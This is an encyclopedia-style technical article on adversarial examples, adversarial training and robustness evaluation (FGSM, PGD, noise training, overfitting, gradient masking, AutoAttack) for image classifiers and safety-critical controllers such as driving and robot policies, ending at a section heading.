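# Adversarial training and robustness guarantees in safety-critical systems

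## Adversarial examples and what safety means in a control loop

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs altered to raise its error, so that the network learns to resist such alterations. Researchers developed it for image classifiers and later applied it to networks that steer cars, fly drones and move robots, where an error can injure someone. The evidence that it makes these machines safer is mixed. In simulation, some kinds of adversarial training keep a controller within its safety limits under attack, while others barely help. In some robot and driving experiments, the adversarially trained network performed worse than the ordinary one.

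An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a neural network gives a wrong output. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for images with changes too small to see that altered a network's classification. The same images tended to cause errors in other networks, including ones trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses essentially the same definition.

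The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007 on the number scale used by the image classifier GoogLeNet, equal to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon.

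The equivalent for a sensor is a false reading. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are slightly off in an unlucky direction, the route may run into a wall. This is an observation attack because only the reading changes, not the car's true position. Ordinary measurement error can produce the same reading without an attacker, and studying the worst case covers both error and attack.

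### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the change, the definition would be empty, since an attacker could simply replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it needs a rule for measuring the size of a change. Two rules are common. For a change δ to an input made of n numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}.$$

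The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, which combines the changes across the whole input.

The choice of norm determines which attacks a budget allows. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained driving networks on colour images of 160 by 48 pixels, or 23,040 numbers each. If an attacker shifts every number by 8 brightness levels out of 255, people barely notice the change. Its ℓ∞ size is 8 and its ℓ2 size is about 1,214. If the attacker instead changes a single number from 0 to 255, both sizes are 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 therefore allows the faint change across the whole image but not the single-number change, while an ℓ2 budget of 300 allows only the single-number change.

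Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a faint change to every input can do so much damage because the small effects add up. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect therefore grows with n, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. They argue that deep networks, although not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

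For a controller, the budget usually represents bounded sensor error, so the attacker may report any state close enough to the true one. Any budget is a modelling choice, and a defence built for one budget is not guaranteed to work against changes outside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the ℓ∞ limit for images but note that finding better measures of what looks similar to a person remains an important direction for research.

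### Training for the average and training for the worst case

Ordinary training starts from n examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$. A loss function L measures how wrong the network's output is, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for the input $x_i$. The formula includes only inputs in the data, so a network can score very well and still fail very close to every training example.

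Robust training changes one thing. Before counting the loss on an example, it looks for the change within the budget that makes the loss largest:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

This is the min-max objective. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the worst δ for the current network. In the outer minimisation, the trainer finds parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst δ. The objective still averages over examples, but takes the worst case separately around each one.

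The two objectives can favor different networks. In an invented example, network P has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered inputs and 3.0 on the worst inputs within the budget, while network Q has losses of 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training selects P and robust training selects Q. Neither choice is a mistake, but Q has a higher average loss than P whenever there is no attack.

Mądry and colleagues stress that if the largest loss within the budget is small, no allowed attack can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But finding the largest loss is usually infeasible for a network of realistic size, so adversarial training instead uses the change with the highest loss that a fast attack algorithm can find. The guarantee then holds only to the extent that this loss is close to the true maximum.

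Each objective has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. Improving one tends to lower the other. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, Lechner and colleagues cite a clean accuracy of 96 percent for ordinary training and 89 percent for the best network from a leading adversarial method. The adversarially trained network therefore makes nearly three times as many errors on unaltered pictures (11 percent against 4). Reported robust accuracy may also be too high. Computing it exactly is intractable for typical networks, so researchers usually report accuracy under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower the figure.

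### From one prediction to a sequence of actions

A classifier labels a picture and is done. A controller acts, and its action changes what happens next. The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a set of states, such as the positions and speeds of a car and its neighbours;
- a set of actions, such as steering angles;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the present state and action are fixed;
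- a reward, a number for each step that measures how well the task is going;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy, here a neural network, turns what the controller observes into an action. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. In an observation attack, the attacker falsifies the state the policy observes, so the policy chooses its action from false information, but the action still takes effect in the true state.

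Reward alone is a poor language for safety, because a large enough bonus for speed can outweigh a collision. The constrained Markov decision process therefore adds a separate cost for each violation of a safety rule, and a limit κ on it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi)\le\kappa,$$

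where π is the policy, $V_r$ its expected discounted total of reward and $V_c$ the same total for cost. So the best policy is the one with the highest reward among those that respect the limit. The limit applies to an expectation, however. Ignoring the discount, a policy with zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in one episode satisfies a limit of 1.

Asking whether a system is robust involves three separate questions: whether a single prediction stays the same under attack, whether the system still completes its task, and whether it keeps to its safety constraint. An answer to one does not answer the others, though people often treat it as if it did.

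A stable policy can still be unsafe. A policy that outputs the same steering angle whatever the camera shows is perfectly stable, since no change to the image can alter its action, but it will drive off the road at the first bend.

An attack can also improve a policy's task performance while making it less safe. In one simulated task used by Liu and colleagues, a car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed threshold. A policy trained to respect the constraint averaged a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16 per episode. When the researchers altered its observations, within a small limit, to increase reward, reward rose to 625 and cost to 184. An operator who monitored only task performance would have seen an improvement. By contrast, an attack designed to change the policy's actions as much as possible cut reward but often failed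 to raise cost, perhaps because a robot that makes poor progress also stays away from the dangerous regions.

### Equal error rates, unequal safety

Counting errors on a recorded dataset is an open-loop test because the network's outputs do not affect later inputs. On the road, the same network runs in a closed loop, where each action changes the next input. A car that drifts left receives images from further left, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

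A model's open-loop score can be a poor predictor of how well it drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer in a simulated town and compared their prediction error on recorded driving with their success at reaching a destination. Among the better half of the models, the correlation had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two models had similar prediction error, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on all of them, typically by turning at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Adding recordings from two sideways-facing cameras raised the correlation to 0.77, which fits the idea that a controller has to cope with views from off the ideal path. These results come from a simulator and fairly simple networks, but *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*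 (2025) still treats the mismatch between offline scores and driving as an open problem, and attributes it partly to averages that hide what happens in the rare dangerous moments.

TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*, based on an interview with Mathias Lechner, gives the example of two networks that each err 5 percent of the time, one sporadically and the other several times in a row. Some made-up figures show why the second may crash. Suppose each controller makes 10 decisions per second and the edge of the car's lane is 1 metre away. Each wrong decision moves the car 0.2 metres towards the edge, and each correct one moves it back 0.1 metres until it is centred.

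| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in 20 seconds | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Pattern | every 20th decision | ten in a row |
| Largest drift | 0.2 m | 2.0 m |
| Outcome | stays in lane | reaches the edge after half a second of errors |

B's pattern matters mainly because errors often share a cause. If errors were independent, even five wrong decisions in a row would occur only about once in 90 hours of driving. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, treats position errors due to rain as independent from one moment to the next. It contrasts them with errors due to the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which recur because the surface stays reflective. An attacker who can alter one observation can presumably alter the next ten.

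Simulations of complete driving systems support the point about runs of errors. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a vehicle could avoid a collision despite detecting the car ahead only some of the time, provided the gaps in detection were short. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested longer gaps by making the lead car vanish from the output of a simulated LiDAR system, which measures distance with laser light. When the car vanished for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision, compared with none without the gaps. The emergency braking system treated the reappearing car as a new object and braked late. The study inserted these errors directly instead of attacking the sensor, so the figure measures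 the harm from a persistent error, not how easily anyone could cause one.

Control engineers can already specify such requirements. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) studies controllers that sometimes miss a computing deadline, under rules that limit the misses in a given number of consecutive periods. Applied to wrong decisions, a rule of "at most one in any 20" would admit controller A and exclude controller B, which a 5 percent limit on the error rate cannot do.

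### Tested, proved, and the order of the defences

A tested defence has withstood the attacks that someone ran against it, but a better attack may still defeat it. A proved, or certified, defence comes with a calculation that bounds the network's loss for every change within the budget. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach as more rigorous but computationally demanding and difficult to scale to large networks.

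The training methods can be ordered by how harmful their altered inputs are. Noise training makes random changes to inputs without searching for harmful ones. Attack-based training computes a harmful change, usually by following the network's gradient, the direction in which small input changes raise the loss fastest. For a controller, the most harmful change at one moment may not be part of the most harmful plan for a whole episode, so the next method trains against an approximation of the optimal adversary, the attacker that does the most total damage possible. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) does this by training the adversary as well as the controller.

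## Training on random noise

Noise training adds one step to ordinary training. Each time the trainer uses an example, they draw a fresh random change δ, add it to the input, keep the correct output as it was and update the network on the result. The change usually comes from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, or from a uniform distribution, in which every value between −ε and ε is equally likely. Keeping the old label makes sense as long as the noise is too weak to change what the picture shows or what the controller ought to do. The objective is

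$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\, L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ is the average over random draws. The min-max objective has a maximum in that place. Noise training therefore prepares a network for typical changes, and it costs little extra because nobody has to search for a harmful one. For a control policy, the trainer adds the noise to each observation while the policy practises its task.

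### Why random changes miss the worst one

A linear model, which adds up its weighted inputs, shows how far apart the typical and the worst change can be. If each input receives independent uniform noise between −ε and ε, the output shifts by a random amount with standard deviation

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad \text{while the worst change shifts it by} \qquad \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1.$$

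Here $\|w\|_2$ is the ℓ2 norm of the weights and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. For n weights of equal absolute value, the worst shift is $\sqrt{3n}$ standard deviations.

In a linear model with 10,000 weights of size 0.01, where each input can change by up to 0.01, random noise typically moves the output by about 0.006. The worst change moves it by 1, or about 173 standard deviations. The chance that a random draw moves the output even a tenth that far is below 1 in 10²¹, so training on random noise will, in practice, never include such a draw.

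The training signal is correspondingly weak. With squared-error loss, averaging over the noise adds exactly $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2/3$ to the loss, or 0.00003 in this example. The worst change would add 1 to the loss of an otherwise exact model. Goodfellow and colleagues note that noise with an average of zero often has essentially no effect on a network's output, and that in many cases it makes the input easier.

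The gap depends heavily on the number of inputs. A cart-pole, the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, has four: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. With four equal weights, the worst change is only 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, and one random draw in 16 pushes all four readings in the harmful direction. So I expect noise to be far more informative for a controller with a few sensors than for one with a camera.

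The simplest attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) samples uniform noise several times at each step and keeps the sample that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated value. This degraded performance on simulated control tasks such as the cart-pole, although a gradient-based attack degraded it more.

The gap between random and worst-case error can reappear over a long episode, even when each reading is a single number. Suppose a controller estimates its position by adding up 100 speed readings. Independent errors partly cancel, but an attacker can push all 100 readings in the same direction. The worst total error is then about 17 standard deviations from the mean.

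### Early trials on images and games

The first experiments showed that random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* used MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51 percent. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

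Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested noise as a defence by training a small MNIST network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The average distortion an attack needed to fool the network on nearly every digit rose from 0.087 to 0.095, while the error rate on unaltered digits rose from 1.6 to 1.8 percent. Adding noise inside the network as well raised the required distortion to 0.099.

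Goodfellow and colleagues ran the more direct comparison, also on MNIST. Their attack moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that raised the loss. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4 percent of the attacked digits. The error rate was 90.4 percent after training with uniform noise of the same maximum size, and 86.2 percent after training with noise that randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel. Training on the attack itself reduced the error rate to 17.9 percent. This is one attack on one easy dataset, but the result agrees with the linear calculation.

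Game-playing policies were just as fragile. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), a change of 0.001 per pixel, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store, often cut a policy's score on Atari games by half or more.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested whether retraining an agent on noise makes it more resilient to attacks. They trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong, continued its training with either uniform noise or gradient attacks on every frame, then froze it and attacked it again. Both kinds of retraining made the agent more resilient, and they concluded only that retraining on gradient attacks "may be more effective" than retraining on noise.

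Training on noise looks more effective here than in the MNIST result, but the noise was much larger than the attack. It ranged up to 0.05 or 0.1 per pixel, which is 50 to 100 times the weakest test attack of 0.001. For a linear unit with equally sized weights on all 1,764 pixels of a frame, that attack shifts the output by only 1.5 to 3 standard deviations of the retraining noise, so random noise this large can imitate the attack.

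Kos and Song called their results preliminary. They tested one fast attack on one game and warned that slower attacks might still succeed. Later work weakened their evidence of resilience. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) showed that attacks of this type can miss the worst outcome because they push a policy away from its preferred action without accounting for where the new action leads. Researchers also moved from training on noise to training on attacks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early example by Behzadan and Munir, who in 2017 added deliberately harmful observations to the stored experience from which an agent learns.

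### What error in noise reveals about adversarial error

Noise is a poor substitute for an attack, but a network's error rate in noise still carries information about how close its adversarial examples are. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier, whose errors all lie beyond a flat boundary at some distance d from the original image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and for Gaussian noise that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. If the classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, then

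$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the probability below it.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent on noisy copies, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original picture. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. A 1 percent error rate under random noise therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Randomised smoothing uses a similar relation to prove robustness.

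According to the formula, noise training would have to cut the error rate in the same noise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000 to double the distance in this example. If an attack moves each of the 3,072 numbers by 8 brightness levels out of 255, a linear classifier with equally sized weights and a 1 percent error rate in noise could withstand it only if σ were about 0.75, or three quarters of the full brightness range. Noise that strong would obscure the picture. With four inputs instead of 3,072, σ would need to be only 0.86 times the most the attacker can change each input.

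Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on image classifiers. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that caused a 1 percent error rate and used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. On average, noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had a larger effect on the noise level and adversarial training had a larger effect on the distance.

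A theorem supports part of this. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem covers only the noisy copies. The evidence for the original image is experimental, and there is at least one clear exception. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially resisted small attacks but classified only 78.2 percent of digits correctly in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to threshold the pixels, a sharply nonlinear operation that helps against small changes but fails under larger ones.

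Ford and colleagues still recommend testing a proposed defence on noisy inputs, because the check takes little compute. Several published defences that only hid the gradient from attackers, without removing the errors, showed no improvement on inputs with Gaussian noise.

### Where noise training helps

Noise training is best suited to disturbances that resemble the noise. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with several kinds of corruption, averaged over five levels of severity:

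| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training (σ = 0.1) | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (random specks from low light) | 59.3% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 74.2% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | 77.0% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |

The overall averages for noise training and adversarial training are almost the same, but they don't show large losses under some conditions. Both methods made the classifier much worse at handling fog, which a car's camera will encounter. Increasing the noise to σ = 0.4 lowered the overall average to 74.7 percent, below that of ordinary training.

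*Keep on Going* (2025) describes how noise and outliers in a humanoid robot's sensor readings lead its controller to choose poor actions. In reinforcement learning, training on similar noise to prepare the controller for these errors also makes the task harder to learn. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 cart-pole study in which policies trained with observation noise did worse than policies trained without it at every noise level tested. Kos and Song had avoided some of this difficulty by first training their agent without noise.

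### Noise against adversaries in recent controllers

The most detailed recent comparison concerns noise in a controller's actions, not its observations. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for training simulated walking robots, using at least 10 random starting points per method. Some policies practised with random changes to every action, and others practised alongside an attacker that learned at the same time. The paper's own method estimates how much reward the policy would collect if the worst allowed change hit every future action, and trains the policy partly on that estimate.

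The table gives the average reward per episode for policies based on TD3, a standard learning algorithm, first without an attack and then under the strongest attack tested.

| Robot | Ordinary | Random noise | Learning attacker | Worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
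| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

Policies trained on random noise did better under attack than ordinarily trained policies on three of the four robots. They also far outperformed policies trained against a learning attacker on Ant and HalfCheetah, where the attacker-trained policies did badly even without an attack. An adversary that is too strong during training can apparently leave a policy little chance to learn the task.

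The worst-case estimate gave the best results on every robot, but under the strongest attack its lead over noise training exceeded the reported standard errors only on Ant. The advantage was clearer with PPO, another standard algorithm. The Hopper policy trained with the worst-case estimate scored 2575 under the strongest attack, compared with 1773 after noise training and 1473 after ordinary training. On Walker2d, noise training lowered the score under attack from 1319 to 899. Nie and colleagues describe the benefits of noise training as limited and unstable.

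These robots have only a handful of motors, so random noise is more likely to produce a harmful change than it would be with a camera image. The scores also measure reward, not safety. Liu and colleagues attacked a noise-trained policy in their safe-control tasks, which measure safety violations separately from reward.

It is less clear whether training against attacks also protects a controller from ordinary noise. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), adversarially trained agents reached their goals more often than ordinary ones under both Gaussian sensor noise and gradient attacks. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), however, random observation noise of size 0.05 sometimes changed the actions of one attack-resistant driving policy by more than 0.2, while the paper's own method kept the change within 0.15. Changes of that size may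 not cause a crash, but they can make the ride unpleasant.

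## Training image classifiers on gradient attacks

Attack-based training replaces random noise with a change computed from the network. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value, and the entry's sign shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel raises the loss. A single backward pass, which ordinary training already uses to update the parameters, computes all the entries. Finding a harmful change that random sampling would almost never produce therefore takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step.

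### One-step and multi-step attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient once:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big).$$

1. Run the network on the image x and compute the loss against the correct label y.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
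4. Add ε to the pixels with a positive sign and subtract ε from those with a negative sign.

For a linear classifier that separates two classes, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the worst change the budget ε allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 percent on ordinary digits and 99 percent after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25.

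In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near the starting image, and the loss may curve before the perturbation reaches its size limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is designed to be fast rather than optimal.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used for training, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

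$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

1. Start from a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value. This is the projection, written $\Pi_\varepsilon$.
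5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a common setting of ten steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a budget of 8 levels out of 255. If a pixel starts 3 levels above its original brightness, three upward steps take it to 5, 7 and 9 levels above, and the projection cuts the 9 back to 8. Because the other pixels have also changed, brightening this one may no longer raise the loss, and the next step can move it back to 6, a correction FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

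Projected gradient descent (PGD) may not find the small change to an image that most increases the classifier's loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from many random points and found that the final losses were similar, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. A worse change that these attacks can't find could still exist.

### The training loop

Adversarial training runs the attack inside ordinary training:

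1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image, using the current network.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with the labels unchanged.
4. Update the parameters to lower that loss.
5. Draw the next batch and attack it afresh, because the network has changed.

The weight update treats the attacked images as fixed, even though the attacks depend on the network's weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. Under mild conditions, if the attack has found the single worst change to an image, the gradient computed with that change held fixed is the correct gradient of the worst-case loss. This justification doesn't apply when the attack falls well short of the maximum loss.

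Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM-attacked images, while Mądry and colleagues trained only on images altered by a stronger, multi-step attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation.

In early experiments on MNIST, adversarial training reduced the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on unaltered digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent, and a larger version reached 0.78 percent. But when the larger network misclassified attacked digits, its average confidence was 81.4 percent, so a system that rejects low-confidence predictions would still accept many of these errors.

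### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM takes much less compute than training on PGD because FGSM needs only one gradient, but it can fail abruptly. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes runs in which accuracy under PGD dropped to nearly zero within a short stretch of training while accuracy under FGSM stayed high, a failure the paper calls catastrophic overfitting.

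A network trained against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) can learn to resist only that attack. FGSM always changes each pixel by the maximum amount allowed, so training can lower the loss for changes of that size and leave it high for smaller ones. The network can then classify an image correctly after a change of 8 intensity levels per pixel but misclassify it after a change of 4. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds these errors because it also tries smaller changes.

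*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows how sudden the failure can be. The table gives a small network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten-step PGD training and after FreeAT, a fast method that uses each gradient computation to update both the attack and the network.

| Budget | FreeAT | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 40.2% | 47.0% |
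| 12/255 | 28.0% | 33.3% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 22.3% |
| 32/255 | 0.0% | 11.5% |

Someone who tested only the two smaller budgets would have seen a modest, steady disadvantage and no sign of the collapse.

Wong and colleagues' fix was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget and to stop training if accuracy under a PGD test suddenly fell. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, instead added a penalty when the gradient at an image disagrees with the gradient at a random point nearby, which keeps the loss close to linear across the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement* penalises examples on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, a version of FGSM with added noise fell to zero accuracy under attack at a budget of 32/255. With the penalty, it kept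 3.5 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for ten-step PGD. The penalty prevents the collapse, but at that budget even PGD, which takes more computation, gives very little protection.

### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through PGD training, typically soon after the learning rate is first reduced. It then falls, even as robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Clean test accuracy usually doesn't fall with it, so a trainer who watches only clean accuracy will keep a less robust network.

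The simplest fix is to hold some images out of training, attack them periodically, and keep the version of the network that classifies the most attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues were already using error on adversarial examples to decide when to stop training in 2014. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone let plain PGD training match nearly all the improvements claimed by later methods, so some of those methods may have looked better mainly because they stopped training at a better time.

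More data also helps, because a network cannot memorise attacks on images that appear only once in training. This is one plausible reason why recent record-setting models are trained on millions of synthetic images.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can raise measured robustness by making the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classification. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. An attacker who finds an adversarial example some other way can still use it.

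Training on FGSM can make a network look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes FGSM-trained networks that resisted attacks computed from their own gradients better than attacks made without access to those gradients. That is backwards, because an attacker with more information should do at least as well. Adding a random step before the gradient step exposed the weakness.

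In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and two, including PGD training, did not. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, using adaptive attacks, which are attacks tailored to each defence. Against a defence that uses rounding, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. Against a defence with random components, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

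*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) supports their verdict with a different measurement, an estimate of how common harmful changes are within the perturbation budget. Most of the broken defences had not made these changes any rarer. The estimates also give reason for caution about sound defences, because many gains in robust accuracy came from removing the last few harmful changes around images that were already almost safe.

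### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an adaptive attack for every new defence takes expert time, and defenders have little incentive to try hard against their own work. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and pushes the image away from its correct label;
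- a second version that pushes the image towards chosen wrong labels, with a loss based on differences between the network's output scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into a chosen wrong class;
- Square Attack, which alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's outputs.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Square Attack does not use gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

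*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, presents a public leaderboard and collection of networks, and includes a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images. One adversarially trained network classified 92 percent of them correctly without an attack and 58 percent under simple PGD. The first attack in AutoAttack cut this to 54 percent and a second to 52 percent. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness, though only by three images.

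RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* shows an early leaderboard, from around 2020, in which four published defences had robust accuracies between 0 and 1.35 percent. RobustBench generally admits only networks that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many defences that merely make attacks harder to compute, but they also limit the leaderboard to part of the field.

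Even within the rules, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modify a finished network by replacing any internal value close to its average with the average itself. They report that this raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. Croce and colleagues list the modified network at 73.10 percent, below the original. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, *MeanSparse* reports an increase from 59.56 to 62.12 percent, while Croce and colleagues list the modified network at 58.92 percent.

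A stronger attack probably explains the lower figures. The added operation passes no gradient for values near the average, and RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks to show the best known estimate for each network. The higher figures still circulate, including in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones.

### TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation

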